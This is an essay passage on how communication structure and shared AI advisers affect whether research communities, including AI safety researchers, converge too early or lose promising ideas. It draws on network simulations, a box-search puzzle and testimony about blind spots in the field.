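The ulcer case is still a good example of lost learning. Palmer cited an earlier study that had warned about the staining method, but hardly anyone was working on bacteria and able to follow up the warning. The case is a poor example of too much communication, and Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find a better one, since a disputed theory usually keeps some supporters. Interpretability researchers' turn away from individual neurons might be one if Cammarata is right that they misread the evidence, but nobody has shown that they would have done better by communicating less.

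### Is it better to communicate less?

The advantage of sparse networks also depends on the settings of Zollman's model. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations at least 10,000 times for each of many settings. With ten scientists, the ring's advantage fell below 2 percentage points when B succeeded 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the ring was right 100% of the time and the connected network 99.12%, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected network.

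Sparse communication therefore helps only when the methods are hard to tell apart, the community is small and each round brings little data. Parts of AI safety fit that description fairly well, because some agendas have only a handful of researchers, decisive results are rare, and experts often disagree about which proposals are good. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that nobody knows which real communities the model describes. They also think it odd to restrict data sharing where data are already scarce, and suggest more stubborn researchers or stricter standards of evidence instead.

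The four teams of doctors show why this is better. Suppose they share all their results but agree to continue until failures outnumber successes by 16. The chance of wrongly giving up is again 0.15%. If the new treatment is worse, an average of 80 patients receive it before everyone stops, the same total as when the teams work separately. But with shared results, no team keeps using the old treatment while another already has strong evidence for the new one.

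Such a run is difficult because, near the end, the teams would be using a treatment they thought had only about a 1% chance of being better. Separate teams can do the same thing without realising it, which may be why keeping teams isolated looks easier than asking them to be patient.

What scientists share with each other also affects which theory they settle on. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulated scientists choosing between the phlogiston and oxygen theories of combustion. Half saw how much gas a burning substance took up, which fitted both theories, and half saw that it gained mass, which fitted only the oxygen theory. When they shared only what each theory predicted, the first group favoured phlogiston and the second favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups favoured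 oxygen. The extra communication corrected the first group's mistake, but it could also have spread one if the confident group had been wrong.

Zollman's scientists can trust their results, whereas safety researchers often can't tell whether an agenda is working. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) reports 2,301 simulations of scientists who could judge a theory only by how well it fit data the community had already collected. The simulated scientists consistently overrated their theories, especially when the problem was complex. When they preferred to copy the theories that looked most successful, they discarded bad theories efficiently but explored less and missed better ones. The gap between apparent and real success also grew.

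A theory can continue to look accurate because its supporters collect data mostly where it works. Similarly, a method for detecting deception in AI models could build an excellent record if researchers tested it only on the kinds of deception it was designed to catch.

Other simulations also favour some variety while a question is open. In *Better than Best*, groups whose members copied a randomly chosen better solution could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (Devezer, Nardin and colleagues, 2018) simulated a mix of scientists, in which some refined the current theory, some tested its limits, some repeated experiments and others proposed theories at random. An even mix gave the best balance between goals such as finding the truth quickly and not abandoning it afterwards. Because these models differ so much, their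 agreement on this point is more persuasive than any one of them.

### Many groups asking the same few AI models

If many safety groups ask the same AI models what to work on, they may converge sooner. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026) gives a puzzle that shows one way this can go wrong. One of 16 boxes contains a prize. Eight searchers can open one box each, and each has a private clue that names the right box 20% of the time.

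| What the searchers do | Chance that somebody finds the prize |
|---|---|
| All open the box that the combined clues favour | 38% |
| Ignore the clues and open eight different boxes | 50% |
| Each follow their own clue | 83% |
| Open the eight boxes that the combined clues rank highest | 86% |

The combined clues are a better guide than any single clue, but the searchers do worst when they all follow them to the same box. If even one searcher gives up a private clue to follow the common recommendation, the group's chance of success falls by 4 percentage points. An AI adviser could avoid this by ranking several options and dividing them among the groups. But private clues help only if they are independent. If all eight came from the same AI model and pointed to the same box, searchers following them would succeed 20% of the time.

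In the puzzle, one searcher is enough to open a box. If a research agenda needs twenty people, it may be sensible to send eight people to it. Convergence also stops being a problem when there are so many clues that the shared recommendation is almost certainly right.

The simulation by Fazelpour and colleagues adds researchers who learn over time. A community of 100 researchers faces 20 yes-or-no choices about method, and the value of each choice depends on five or nine of the others. In each round, a researcher may copy their most successful contact, try changing one choice within their own speciality, or ask an AI system. The system can advise on ten of the choices and recommends whatever the most successful researcher in the community is doing. Researchers adopt a change only if it improves their results.

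Fazelpour and colleagues varied how often researchers asked the system, how many choices they could explore without it, and how closely the ten choices it covered were linked to the other ten. They ran each combination 1,000 times. The system reduced the variety of methods by 25% on average. When at least 80% of the links stayed within each set of ten, light or moderate use still led to better final results. When 70% or fewer did, the system helped little at best, and heavy use made results worse.

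Skilled communities could lose more from using the system. When researchers could explore 15 of the 20 choices themselves, it helped them early on but often left them worse off in the end than if they had not used it. Recommending the methods of a randomly chosen researcher from the top tenth helped only when the two sets of choices were largely separate. Advice tailored to each researcher helped in more cases, but the simulated adviser knew the exact effect of each change, which no real adviser does.

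The simulated researchers could also tell immediately whether advice had helped, so they lost only one round to bad advice. A safety group might need years to find out. The simulation may therefore understate the harm. However, it can't show how common the problem is, and no study seems to have measured how often safety groups let AI models choose their projects.

The risk is greater if the same models also judge the ideas. Models from different companies tend to make the same errors, so an idea that one model underrates may get a low score from all of them. If research groups then don't test the idea, they will publish no evidence for it, and later models trained on the published research will probably give it a low score too.

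*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* recommends the opposite use of AI. It argues that scientific breakthroughs are more likely to come from teams of AI agents that think differently than from one superintelligent system. Such teams would search more widely, keep unpopular hypotheses alive for longer and let some agents be careful while others speculate.

Some of its evidence is weak. It repeats the story that Palmer's study nearly ended research on bacteria, and all its examples of varied research, such as the COVID-19 vaccines and the structure of DNA, are successes. A fair test would include fields that tried many approaches and made no progress. The case for searching widely is stronger, and Nakajima's arithmetic supports it.

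AI agents that differ enough may be hard to build. The paper acknowledges that current multi-agent systems fall short, and copies of one model with different instructions may still share its mistakes. But a group could reduce lost learning more simply by keeping a few AI agents testing an agenda that its human researchers had dropped.

### Does AI safety have shared blind spots?

Most of the evidence that safety researchers share blind spots is testimony from people in or near the field. The forum post that warned of "correlated mistakes" attributed them to a common reading list, chiefly Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It also said that newcomers had to accept the basic premises before others thought them worth talking to.

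Its best example was an objection by Ben Garfinkel, who argued that the classic case for a sudden leap in AI rested on a confusion between two leaps, one to human-level AI and one from there to superintelligence. If Garfinkel was right, many people had overlooked the same flaw in the argument, though researchers did eventually hear about it. A commenter added that most active researchers seemed to know Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's views but accept only parts of them.

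More recent accounts appear in Transformer. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academics who study language models complained that newcomers to interpretability reinvented existing methods. David Krueger, an AI professor, reported that when safety researchers outside universities explained why they avoided academic venues, they gave reasons such as "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

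These accounts make it plausible that the field is insular, but they don't show that insularity has led it to wrong conclusions. Hendrycks may simply disagree with the interpretability researchers. The complaint about reinvention is more useful because somebody could check it by comparing new papers with old ones.

Measurements of this kind of convergence are scarcer. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) studies which researchers in AI safety and AI ethics write papers together. Its network contains 4,564 authors and leaves out those with only one paper, who make up about 78% of the total and probably include most newcomers. Such a network can show how separate the two communities are, but not whether their views have converged, because people who never work together can make the same mistake and co-authors can disagree.

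The *TASTE* study measured judgements directly and found some evidence against the idea that safety researchers all think alike. Its ten safety researchers came from just two hubs, yet they agreed about which of two proposals was better only slightly more often than chance. They might still have shared assumptions that none of the proposals questioned. Someone could test this by collecting separate forecasts from safety researchers and outsiders, then checking whether the safety researchers' errors were more alike than the outsiders', but no one seems to have done so.

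### When an option deserves to be dropped

Further tests of an unpopular option are worthwhile only while they have a reasonable chance of changing somebody's mind. The four teams of doctors can reduce their chance of abandoning a better treatment by agreeing to persist for longer, but then more patients will receive the new treatment if it turns out to be worse. If they share all their results, the trade-off is as follows:

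| Give up when failures outnumber successes by | Chance of abandoning a better treatment | Average number of patients given a worse one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 20 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 40 |
| 12 | 0.8% | 60 |
| 16 | 0.15% | 80 |

Going from 4 to 8 exposes 20 more patients to a worse treatment and cuts the risk of a mistake by 16 percentage points. Going from 12 to 16 exposes another 20 but cuts the risk by only 0.6 points.

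For some options, more testing no longer helps. Louis and Dubova mention N-rays, a supposed form of radiation that dozens of physicists reported detecting before others showed that it did not exist. A funder who then kept a few physicists working on N-rays for the sake of variety would have wasted their time. Prolonged disagreement can also serve people who benefit from delay. Tobacco companies, for example, paid for research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease.

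Few people were working on the bacterial hypothesis in 1954. A stain that could reveal the bacteria already existed, but Palmer had not used it. A funder deciding which unpopular safety agendas to support could ask what result would bring researchers back to each one, and whether anyone has properly looked for it.
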